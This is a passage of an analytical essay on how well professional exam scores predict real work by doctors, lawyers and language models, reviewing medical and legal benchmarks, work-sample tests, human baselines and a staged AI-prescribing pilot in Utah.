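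Both studies come from researchers linked to NBME, which develops the exam. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a post on a medical education blog, points out that nobody else can repeat the work without every doctor's scores. It also objects that Norcini's study left out doctors who called themselves hospitalists (specialists in treating hospital patients), although it measured hospital outcomes. Its main complaint is that the study attributes each patient's outcome to one doctor, when hospital patients are usually also treated by emergency staff, specialists and doctors covering at night. Finally, high scores help young doctors get into better training programmes, so the training might explain the lower death rate among their patients.

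This last objection is less important for prediction alone, because a score can predict good care without causing it, as long as high scores and good training continue to go together. It matters a great deal when applying the result to language models, because a model does not get training at a better hospital by scoring well.

Researchers at the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which runs the certification exam for internists, studied 6,898 newly trained hospitalists and 455,120 hospital stays. According to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), compared with patients of doctors in the bottom quarter of exam scores, patients of those in the top quarter had an 8% lower risk of dying within seven days of admission and a 9% lower risk of returning to hospital within seven days of discharge. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors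 at the end of their training showed no such link.

That last result complicates any study that uses supervisors' opinions as the measure of good work. A review of research on trainees, *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, describes a study of family doctors in which licensing scores predicted scores on later exams but not supervisors' ratings. This might mean that exams predict only other exams or, given the ABIM results, it might equally mean that the ratings are poor. A British study, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, linked low marks on two postgraduate exams to later action by the regulator, a measure that depends less on one supervisor.

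The licensing studies also exclude doctors who failed the exam. This restriction of range usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Height, for example, predicts basketball ability well among adults in general but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Abulela and colleagues argue that their 6% is probably an underestimate for this reason. They may be right, but the size of the underestimate cannot be determined from the records.

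### What is known about the bar exam

The evidence for lawyers is thinner and less encouraging. Researchers in Nevada wrote to 1,414 recently admitted lawyers, and 524 agreed to take part. Supervisors, peers and judges rated them on 26 skills, such as analysing a problem and dealing with clients. A lawyer whose first bar exam score was one standard deviation higher got ratings about 0.2 points higher from judges, on a five-point scale, and about 0.1 points higher from supervisors. Ratings from peers did not vary with exam scores. The researchers concluded that the exam does not meaningfully predict how effective a lawyer will be.

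The study has weaknesses that could hide a real link. The lawyers nominated their own raters, and few people nominate someone they expect to rate them poorly. Everyone in the sample had eventually passed the exam, although using first-attempt scores, some of which were fails, reduced this problem. And if lawyers' ratings are as unreliable as the doctors' ratings may be, even a perfect exam would not predict them.

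Disciplinary records don't depend on raters, but they have other problems as a measure of performance. In Tennessee, the rate of discipline among lawyers who had needed two attempts at the bar exam was double the rate among those who had needed only one. However, only about a quarter of one percent of American lawyers were publicly disciplined in 2019, often for reasons that have little to do with knowledge of the law, such as not returning a client's calls.

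In a much smaller experiment, 16 lawyers with strong professional reputations sat a simulated multiple-choice bar exam. None passed, and those who had practised longest got the fewest answers right. The lawyers had no reason to revise and nothing at stake, so the result is weak evidence of how well the exam screens beginners. It does show that people can be good at the work without being able to pass the exam again.

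### Why a link in people may not hold for models

A doctor's exam score reflects more than knowledge. Doctors who score well have usually worked hard for years, learned quickly and paid attention on the wards. One who knows the dose of a blood thinner has probably also seen a patient bleed. The exam does not need to test these qualities and experiences separately, because they accompany the score in almost every candidate. The studies of deaths and readmissions measure the combined effect of all of these and knowledge.

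A language model gets its knowledge mostly from text, so it won't necessarily have the other skills that usually accompany that knowledge in people. It can know the guidelines on chest pain without having learned to ask the patient follow-up questions or to notice that the notes describe a different patient. The 6% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much better a model would perform on real work than one with a lower score.

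However, building a larger model or training it for longer tends to improve many abilities at once. Higher exam scores could therefore go with better work across models too, though for a different reason than in people. Several groups have tried to measure whether they do.

### Exam questions matched to patient records

Alaa and colleagues ran this test on MedQA. For each question, they took the right answer, usually a drug or a diagnosis, and searched a large hospital's records for about ten doctors' notes that listed it under "Assessment and Plan". They removed the plan from each note so it would not give away the decision, then attached the original exam question and its options. A model thus had to answer the same question about one exam patient and about ten real ones.

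Their measure, α, is the chance that the model is right on a real case given that it was right on the matching exam question:

α = P(correct on real case | correct on MedQA)

If a correct exam answer guaranteed a correct answer on a real case, α would be 1. Alaa and colleagues compared α with each model's overall accuracy on the real cases and found little difference for several models. Llama 3 had an α of 0.56 and an overall accuracy of 0.48, and GPT-4 had 0.29 and 0.28. The researchers concluded that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct clinical one.

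The comparison with overall accuracy makes the link look weaker than it is, because the overall figure already includes the cases that α counts. A better comparison is with β, the accuracy on real cases when the model got the exam question wrong. The paper does not give β, but it follows from the other numbers. If m is the score on MedQA, then

overall accuracy = mα + (1 − m)β

For Llama 3, 0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56 + 0.46β, which makes β about 0.39. The last column of this table does the same sum for every model, assuming that each question had the same number of notes:

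| Model | MedQA | Real cases | α (exam answer right) | β (exam answer wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Five of the seven models were at least 17 percentage points more accurate on real cases when they had answered the related exam question correctly than when they had missed it. Exam answers therefore helped predict how a model would do on similar patients, but far less than one would want. Even after a correct exam answer, no model was right on more than 56% of the real cases.

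Across the seven models, MedQA scores had almost no correlation with accuracy on real cases (about −0.06). Llama 3 had the second-lowest score on the exam but the highest accuracy on the real cases. In the paper's text, GPT-4 ranks first on MedQA, but in its table the top score belongs to PMY MedLlama, a version of Llama adapted for medicine.

GPT-4's result is hard to interpret, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge, because the model often gave no answer on the real notes. Declining to advise on a real patient's record is a different kind of mistake from naming the wrong drug. The matching was also crude, since a note that mentions the right drug may concern a patient to whom the exam question hardly applies. Alaa and colleagues concede that a better measure of similarity is needed. They suggest that real cases were harder because practice does not come with answer options, but according to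 their appendix, they kept the options in. A better explanation is that the real notes contained many more medical concepts than the exam's descriptions.

The models tested are also old, and α, the accuracy on real cases that follow a right exam answer, would not work well for new ones. If a model gets 97% of MedQA right, nearly all the real cases follow a right exam answer, so α has to be almost equal to overall accuracy on the real cases, whether or not exam scores predict it. If that model got 48% of the real cases right, its α could not be above 0.495. The useful number would be β, the accuracy on cases that follow a wrong exam answer, but it would rest on about 40 questions.

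### Law exams and Chinese court cases

*LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared performance on exams and cases using more and newer models. The exam half has 861 questions, of which 603 are American, 94 Chinese, 86 British and 78 Australian. The case half draws 138 legal issues from 56 concluded Chinese judgments with the names removed. For each issue, the model had to write one analysis defending the court's decision and another attacking it, for a total of 276 prompts. The model could use only the facts supplied and had to recall the relevant law.

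GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, marked all the answers. It compared each exam answer with a reference answer, and gave the case answers separate marks for the relevance of the law cited, for keeping to the facts and instructions, and for the soundness of the argument. The 28 entries include some models twice with different reasoning settings, and none are from Anthropic.

The correlation between exam and case scores was 0.817. With only 28 entries, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.93, but even 0.56 would be a clear positive correlation. This is the best evidence so far that exam scores give some indication of how models handle casework.

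It is less use for choosing between good models. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 45.6 on the exam and 31.6 on the cases, far below everything else. Without it the correlation falls to 0.72. A law firm would not have considered LLaMA 3.1 8B anyway. It would be looking at models like the eleven with the highest exam scores:

| Model | Exam | Cases, marked by GPT-5.5 | Ten of the cases, marked by lawyers |
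|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 High | 88.0 | 92.8 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 85.6 | 82.9 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.2 | 73.3 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Low | 85.0 | 73.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.6 | 73.6 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 82.5 | 82.2 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Medium | 79.7 | 91.0 | 79.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 76.6 | 73.5 | 76.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.8 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
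| DeepSeek R1 | 75.8 | 72.3 | 70.8 |

Among these eleven, the correlation between the first two columns is only 0.18. Take out GPT-5.5 High and it is −0.14.

Part of the fall is restriction of range, as with the doctors. There is a standard formula for how much to expect. If r is the correlation in the whole group and u is the spread of exam scores in the smaller group divided by the spread in the whole group, the correlation in the smaller group should be about

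ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The standard deviation of the exam scores is about 9.5 points for all 28 entries and 4.6 for these eleven, so u is 0.48 and the formula gives a correlation of 0.56. The actual correlation, 0.18, is well below that, but with only eleven points its plausible range runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7. The data are therefore consistent with either a moderate link among the leading models or none. Either way, a gap of a few exam points is not a reliable guide to which model will do better on the cases. Grok 4.5 and its predecessor Grok 4.3, just below this group, both scored 74.4 on the exam, but the newer model scored 10 points higher on the cases.

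Scores on the American exam questions predicted scores on the Chinese cases about as well (0.820) as scores on the Chinese exam questions did (0.788). Knowing American law on secured loans doesn't help with a Chinese malpractice dispute, so much of the 0.817 correlation must come from differences in the models' general ability to read, reason and write.

Han and colleagues checked this with C-Eval, a general test of knowledge in Chinese, using 14 of the models and a slightly different set of case scores. C-Eval's correlation with the case scores was 0.808, about the same as the Chinese legal exam's 0.831. Without LLaMA 3.1 8B, C-Eval's correlation fell to −0.522 and the legal exam's to 0.616. In this small sample, then, the legal exam provided information about legal work that the general test did not. Han and colleagues call these checks exploratory, which is appropriate with only 13 models.

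### Who marks the casework

All of these case scores depend on GPT-5.5's marking. To check it, two practising Chinese lawyers marked all 28 entries' answers to ten of the case prompts, without knowing which model had written them. On individual answers, the correlation between GPT-5.5's marks and the lawyers' average mark was 0.312. On a sample of exam answers, where GPT-5.5 had a reference answer, its correlation with human markers was 0.910.

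The disagreement changes how the models rank. On the same ten prompts, GPT-5.5 gave GPT-5.4 Mini 91.7 and the lawyers gave it 76.7. GPT-5.5 gave Gemini 3 Flash 70.8 and the lawyers gave it 82.5, which moved it up 15 places. This pattern would appear if GPT-5.5 favoured the style of its own model family, which Han and colleagues say they cannot rule out even though they hid the models' names. Using the lawyers' marks instead of GPT-5.5's raises the correlation with the exam among the top eleven models from 0.18 to about 0.44, although ten prompts are a small sample for judging a model.

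The lawyers also disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.68 on the relevance of the law cited and 0.56 on the other two criteria. Some of the gap between GPT-5.5 and the lawyers therefore comes from the difficulty of marking legal argument. Averaging over the ten answers from each model improves agreement, giving a correlation of 0.70 between GPT-5.5 and the lawyers.

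The general level of the scores also depends on the marking scheme. Han and colleagues' first scheme gave the models an average of 77 on the cases. A stricter one gave 58, far below the marks of one of the lawyers, so they loosened it until the average was 73. The exam average was also 73, but a different scheme would have produced a different gap, so the match doesn't show that models do equally well on exams and cases.

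The models' errors are informative whatever their marks. In one case, a court had refused a patient's request for a second expert assessment. Models defending the refusal cited suitable rules but added details about how the first assessment was done that were not in the facts. An exam marker might let this pass, but a lawyer who invents evidence in a brief is in serious trouble.

### Wider tests of medical work

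BRIDGE, a large project from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, tests models on many kinds of medical work, including triage, extracting facts from notes, diagnosis and billing codes. It covers 14 specialties and nine languages. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that the best of 95 models scored 44.8% on BRIDGE, while the top score on medical exams was 92.

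The two scores are not on the same scale. Giving a patient's record exactly the right billing codes is a different kind of task from choosing one of four options, and a human coder might not get close to 100% either. Without a clinician's score on the same tasks, the 44.8% score shows that the models have a lot of room to improve, but not how they compare with the people now doing the work.

MedHELM, developed at Stanford, began with a list of what people in healthcare do. Its makers had 29 clinicians check the list, which has 121 tasks in five categories, and then found or built 37 tests to cover it. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) gives these results for nine models from 2024 and early 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1:

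| Category | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|
| Communicating with patients | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
| Supporting clinical decisions | 0.63–0.77 |
| Helping with research | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration | 0.53–0.63 |

The low scores on administration are interesting because it takes up much of a hospital's time and no medical exam tests it. The paper suggests that hospitals' administrative data is unlike anything in the models' training. But the marking also differed between categories. Three language models marked most of the writing tasks, and their average marks for clarity were between 4.7 and 5 out of 5, while most administrative tasks had one right answer. Some of the gap between 0.85 for writing and 0.63 for administration may therefore come from more generous marking of the writing tasks.

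The makers compared their model markers with clinicians on 56 answers from two of the tests. Agreement was 0.47 on a scale up to 1, slightly better than the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.43). This is reassuring about the markers, but such low agreement among clinicians raises doubts about whether a clinical note has a correct mark.

MedHELM also includes several sets of exam questions, such as MedQA, and the models that led on these only partly overlapped with those that led on other work. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini were among the leaders on both the exam-style questions and clinical documents. GPT-4o was among the leaders only on the questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only on the documents. A hospital that used exam scores to choose between those last two could have picked the worse one for writing notes.

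### People using a chatbot

Work also involves other people, and none of the tests above include them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 members of the British public. Each person read descriptions of medical situations and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group could rely on whatever they would normally use at home.

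When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, about what one would expect from their exam results. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time. These users chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the models alone. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The chatbots had the relevant medical knowledge, but it got lost in their conversations with users. People left out important symptoms, and sometimes the chatbot mentioned the right condition but the person did not take it up. Exam questions avoid both problems because the question writer has already chosen the relevant details and written them down. Bean and colleagues also found that neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how poorly conversations with real people would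 go.

The three models are from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, which would close some of the gap. The participants were also acting out a situation, and somebody with real chest pain might describe it more fully or less fully. But the experiment is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned the help people got, so the finding that the chatbots did not help is better supported than most of the correlations.

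### Why the studies disagree

LEGALSCOPE can be read as good news for exams and BRIDGE as bad news because they measure different things. A correlation shows whether the models that do better on one test also do better on another, regardless of how high their scores are. If every model scored 40 points lower on casework than on the exam, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the exam would still be badly misleading about how well any of them does the job. BRIDGE's 44.8% measures the level of performance, so it is compatible with an exam that ranks models perfectly.

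The choice of models matters as much. LEGALSCOPE tested models ranging from a small one from 2024 to some of the strongest of 2026, and almost any two tests of language ability will correlate across so wide a range. Alaa and colleagues tested seven models, five of them from a leaderboard of medical models, which developers could have tuned for exam questions. Such tuning would raise exam scores without improving performance on the ward, which might be why they found no correlation. GPT-4's refusals also account for some of the lack of correlation.

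The studies also differ in what they count as "real work". LEGALSCOPE uses case summaries tidied by a researcher, and states that it doesn't test the handling of a full case file. Alaa and colleagues added an exam question to the end of doctors' actual notes. Only Bean and colleagues included a person working with the model. The gap between exam and work performance seems to grow as the tasks get messier, but this is still a suspicion because there are few studies and they also differ in their models and marking.

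None of them measures whether patients lived, as the studies of doctors did. To repeat the Pennsylvania study with models, researchers would need dozens of models, good and bad, each treating hundreds of patients. No hospital would let a bad model treat patients, so models with low scores would be missing from the data, just as doctors who failed the exam are.

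## Deciding whether a model is ready for the job

A clinic or accountancy firm considering a language model has to decide from exam scores, tests on samples of real work, and whatever it can learn by giving the model a small part of the job under supervision. It can't wait for a study like the one that linked doctors' exam scores to their patients' survival.

### What a job involves beyond the exam

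At work, unlike in an exam, somebody has to ask for the relevant facts, because people leave out important ones, as they did in the British chatbot experiment. Some tests don't let a model ask. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a *Nature Health* paper which found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. A member of OpenAI's health team replied that the test had required a multiple-choice answer after a single message. When OpenAI let the model respond freely, it asked for more information in over 80% of the worrying cases, as a good nurse would. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and asking a question doesn't guarantee good advice afterwards.

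Real records can also be wrong or out of date, and some test makers now include such records on purpose. *ShellBench* (2026) reports that AutomationBench has misleading records among the data for its 600 business workflows, and that Workspace-Bench includes several old versions of some files. A model that uses the first figure it finds without checking it will do badly on these tests, but will lose few points for this on an exam.

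Exam questions are mostly independent, so one mistake loses one mark. In a long piece of work, later steps depend on earlier ones. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each right 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. A person or model that rechecks its work will do better than this. But ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of professional tasks, reports that models' early mistakes of principle often made everything after them unusable.

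Many exams discourage the skill of knowing when to stop or refer a case to somebody else. The American exam for nuclear reactor operators gives no credit for a blank answer, so a candidate with no idea should guess. Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and ten wrongly, while model B answers 85 correctly, gets two wrong and refers 13 to a colleague. Model A scores higher on the exam, but most clinics would rather have model B. A researcher can measure this skill by letting the model decline questions and reporting wrong answers separately from referrals.

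Professionals also have to explain things to clients, win their trust and work out what they really want. They answer for their mistakes too, and a doctor who makes a serious one can lose their licence. Because a model holds no licence, a person or a company has to take responsibility for its work. If a professional signs each document, they need time to read it properly, which uses up some of the time the model saved.

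Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review of studies of medical models in which only 5% used real patient data, and very few tested writing prescriptions or talking to patients. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the magazine that researchers should collect the questions people ask a model during pilots, and that hospitals should publish lists of the AI tools they use. She also says that multiple-choice questions don't indicate how real doctors perform. That is too strong, because there is evidence linking doctors' exam scores to patient deaths, though the link is small.

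### How many mistakes a job can tolerate

The reactor operators' exam shows why a score near the pass mark can justify very different decisions. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam used the 14 exam papers on engineering fundamentals from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021. Each has 50 four-option questions and a pass mark of 80%, with no rounding up. They chose Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model small enough to run on one workstation, because power companies often can't send plant data to outside firms.

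At first, the model answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed no papers. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 other exam questions with worked explanations and let it search government engineering handbooks. It reached 79.8% and passed eight papers. A model whose long-run accuracy was exactly at the 80% pass mark would also pass about eight of the 14.

Because the model still gets about one answer in five wrong, Hwang and colleagues would limit it to an assistive role. It could look up reference material and check an operator's reasoning, while the licensed operator makes the decisions. The regulator accepts the same error rate from a person who scores 80%, but that person must also pass a written exam about a particular plant and an operating test before getting a licence. The fundamentals exam papers don't cover emergency procedures or test judgment in real time.

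The model's average also concealed a weakness. On one 2015 exam paper it scored 68%, about 11 points below its average for that type of reactor, though the untrained model had scored only slightly lower than usual on the same paper. The researchers suspect that the training questions covered its topics poorly, and they warn that the model's confidence would not alert an operator to such a gap. Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they can have gaps too.

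The tolerable error rate depends on what a mistake costs and who is likely to catch it. Let e be the share of outputs with a serious mistake, d the share of those mistakes that a reviewer catches, h the cost of a mistake that gets through, and c the cost of reviewing one output. Review is worth paying for when

e × d × h > c

If 5% of a model's outputs contain a mistake, a reviewer catches 80% of those mistakes, and each review costs $20, then review saves money when a mistake costs more than $500. A shop might therefore publish a model's product descriptions without review, while a tax firm should check every return. If a mistake costs $1 billion, the same review would save money even if only one output in a million were wrong. No exam has enough questions to establish an error rate that low.

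### Tests on samples of real work

A work sample is a test made of real or realistic job tasks, graded by professional standards. Several large ones now exist, and they measure success in different ways.

For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting to write 80 tasks like those they might give a junior colleague. One is to write an investment memo on how a vaccine charity raised money from bond markets. Each task took 10 to 20 hours to write and has about 15 to 60 yes-or-no criteria. Experts who marked the same answers almost always agreed on whether a criterion was met (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more closely than the lawyers who graded legal arguments in LEGALSCOPE. GPT-5 had the highest score, 65.9%, but that result is more than a year old.

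*Xpertbench* has 1,346 tasks in fields such as finance, law, education and engineering. It tested models on 245 of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 66.2%. Scores varied greatly by field. GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% in finance and 42.8% in engineering and applied science, so its overall score of 64.8% would mislead a firm in either field. A model graded the answers, using one expert-graded answer per task as a guide.

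In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. It covers 44 occupations, but according to *APEX-Accounting* (2026), only five of the 220 tasks in GDPval's public set are for accountants and auditors, so one more win would move a model's accounting result by 20 points. Preferences are also relative, so an expert can prefer one of two reports when neither is good enough to send to a client.

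The broadest of these tests is *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by the University of California, Berkeley. It contains 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, most of them based on projects that had taken experts days or weeks. The team tested AI agents, which are models that can operate a computer, on about 150 public tasks. Where possible, a program checks the finished file against the expert's. In many tasks, the agent scores zero unless it meets a set condition. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make the tool collide with something. This is close to the "cardinal error" rule in the Polish legal exam.

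The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, completed 24.0% of the tasks in full, and Claude Code running Claude Fable 5 completed 22.0%. No agent completed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks, partly because the researchers put tasks in that group when most agents failed them completely. About three quarters of the failures they studied from an older Claude model came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge. Exams on standard professional knowledge might not reveal such gaps.

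The Remote Labor Index measures how often people judge an AI agent's work on paid freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Best model | Result | What the result counts |
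|---|---|---|---|
| *ProfBench*, 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.9% | Experts' criteria met |
| *Xpertbench*, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | Experts' criteria met, weighted by importance |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 24.0% | Tasks completed in full |
| Remote Labor Index, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Projects at least as good as a professional's |

Much of the difference between the rows comes from partial credit. A task in *Xpertbench* has 17 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time would score 90%, but it would meet all of them on only about 17% of tasks if its mistakes were independent. Mistakes tend to cluster in harder tasks, so the real share would be higher.

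Other tests show the same gap between earning partial credit and getting a task completely right. On the easiest group of tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, Codex earned 65% of the marks but completed only 38% of the tasks. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% on business cases with partial credit, and much less when an answer had to meet every criterion. In *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), all 12 models earned more than 71% of the marks, yet the best of them got only 57% of the tasks completely right, even with three attempts at each. The models usually found the right amount and one side of an entry, but put the other side in the wrong account. These errors would leave a client with an incorrect ledger, but a mostly right draft may still save time for an accountant who is going to check it anyway.

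Low scores on these tests also need careful reading, because the test makers often choose tasks that are hard for the models available at the time. Most of these tests, like BRIDGE, lack a professional's score for comparison.

### Where models now beat professionals

Mercor, a company that builds tests of AI models from professional work, gave people the same tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports on 12 licensed American accountants, with an average of five and a half years' experience, who worked on four scenarios for closing a company's books at the end of a month. The accountants had to search the company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table.

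The accountants averaged about 37%, and the best results were around 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts. Each took it less than ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Each criterion met cost $0.21 with Claude and $10.35 with an accountant on the median American wage. OpenAI's o3 had passed the accountants' average in spring 2025. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models' perfect scores left no room for improvement.

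On well-defined tasks of this kind, models are now more accurate, faster and much cheaper than licensed accountants. The size of the gap depends partly on the tasks, which their writers designed to defeat models, with compounding traps that let a single overlooked number ruin a score. The writers expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no earlier knowledge of the company. Barton says that the study left out client communication and asking the right questions, and that it does not show accountants are replaceable. All 12 accountants had passed their licensing exam, so passing did not guarantee a good score here for people either.

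Models have also matched or beaten professionals elsewhere. The Stanford law professors preferred a model's explanations of contract law to their colleagues', and Fable 5.2's result means an agent now does about two in five of the index's freelance projects at least as well as a professional. A customer still has to find out which projects were done well, and gains little if that takes an expert as long as doing the work.

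Models do less well on work that is harder to specify. According to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting, well short of the perfect scores in the accounting study. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One research group's work is a narrow sample, but any employer can run the same kind of test on its own past projects and will learn more from it than from a public score.

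### A perfect score as a product claim

OpenEvidence makes an AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions, and says 40% of American physicians use it. In 2025 it announced that its system was the first AI to score 100% on the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A doctor could easily read this as evidence that the tool is more reliable than a general chatbot.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. The comparison used 500 questions from MedQA and 500 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that marks answers to health questions against criteria that physicians agreed on.

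| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The 89.6% score doesn't directly contradict the 100% score, because MedQA's questions don't come from the exam itself. OpenEvidence's score was also too close to Claude's for this test to distinguish the two. The gap on HealthBench is much larger, and the general models did better on completeness, communication and awareness of context.

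A later version of the comparison, with newer models, appeared in *Nature Medicine*, and the general models did better again. According to Kucharski, OpenEvidence replied on LinkedIn that general models had already seen the questions and answers, and that HealthBench rewards arbitrary matters of style. It gave an example in which its tool lost 20% for leaving out a particular email header. It also pointed out that the researchers had added a third test only after reviewers criticised the first two. Kucharski could not check all of this, but the published reviews raise the worry that the same organisations design the tests, set the scoring rules and train the models.

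The complaint about HealthBench is partly fair, because OpenAI made the test, an OpenAI model marked the answers in the 2025 study, and an OpenAI model came first. OpenAI's role could have helped GPT-5, but it doesn't easily explain why Google's and Anthropic's models also beat both clinical tools by at least 12 points. The contamination argument applies equally to the company's own claim, because licensing exam questions and close copies of them have been online for years. Kucharski asks whether anyone would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the tool had done badly on it.

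A hospital would buy the tool to help its doctors make better decisions, but neither the claim nor the rebuttal measures whether it does. Vishwanath and colleagues call for clinical trials that follow patients' outcomes.

### Permission in stages

Utah is testing an AI system under something like the supervised experience that most professions require of beginners. A pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets a system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that month that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review each decision afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

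If the physician finds no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would get through 100 patients without one about 5% of the time. After 500 patients with no serious mistakes, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, but for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding, a regulator might want a limit of one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 patients without a serious mistake. Weekly samples matter too, because a new version of the model could perform differently. If the rate rose to 5%, a sample of 20 prescriptions would include at least one serious mistake about 64% of the time.

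The calculation assumes that the physician notices mistakes. Kucharski describes a study of an AI adviser in Kenyan primary care clinics, covering almost 1,500 patient visits. Its advice agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time and corrected risky decisions by clinicians in about 8% of visits. But the clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggested changes to their notes, and when they acted on its advice, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than helpful ones. A pilot could measure how often the physician catches mistakes by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to those awaiting approval. The pilot would need to stop these prescriptions before they reached a patient.

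Some harms, such as a slow allergic reaction, may also appear after the review, so somebody has to follow up with the patients. A good record with acne supports prescribing only for acne. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but a renewal follows a doctor's earlier decision, while a new prescription requires a diagnosis.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

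Claims about a model range from knowing a subject to being able to work alone, and a strong result for one claim doesn't establish a more demanding one. Direct evidence of how well a model does the job can also make an exam score unnecessary. For example, a clinic that has checked 30,000 of a system's prescriptions has little reason to ask how the system did on a licensing exam.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
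|---|---|---|
| Knows the syllabus | A high closed-book score on an exam newer than the model's training data, with a reliable answer key | Claude Fable 5 on the 2026 Japanese finance exams |
| Would pass the exam | Every part of the exam, including written answers and images, under the board's own pass rule and over several sittings | Eight passes in 14 on the reactor fundamentals papers, which are only one part of the exam |
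| Knows more than human candidates | The same questions for both, and a clearly described reference population | Four models on Japan's medical exam |
| Can do a particular task | Realistic files, results for whole tasks, and marking that fails an answer with a fatal mistake | GPT-5.5 on *Agents' Last Exam* |
| Does the task as well as a professional | Professionals doing the same task with their usual tools and time, and markers who don't know who did which | Claude Opus 5 against 12 accountants, without the usual colleagues |
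| Helps the people who use it | Random assignment of people to work with or without the model | The British chatbot experiment, which found no benefit |
| May act if a professional approves each decision | The model's error rate on local cases, and the share of its mistakes that the professional catches | Utah's first 100 patients |
| May act without review of each decision | A long record of checked cases in the same narrow task, an error limit set in advance, regular samples, a way to stop the system, and somebody who answers for harm | Utah's patients after the 500th, if the earlier record is good enough |
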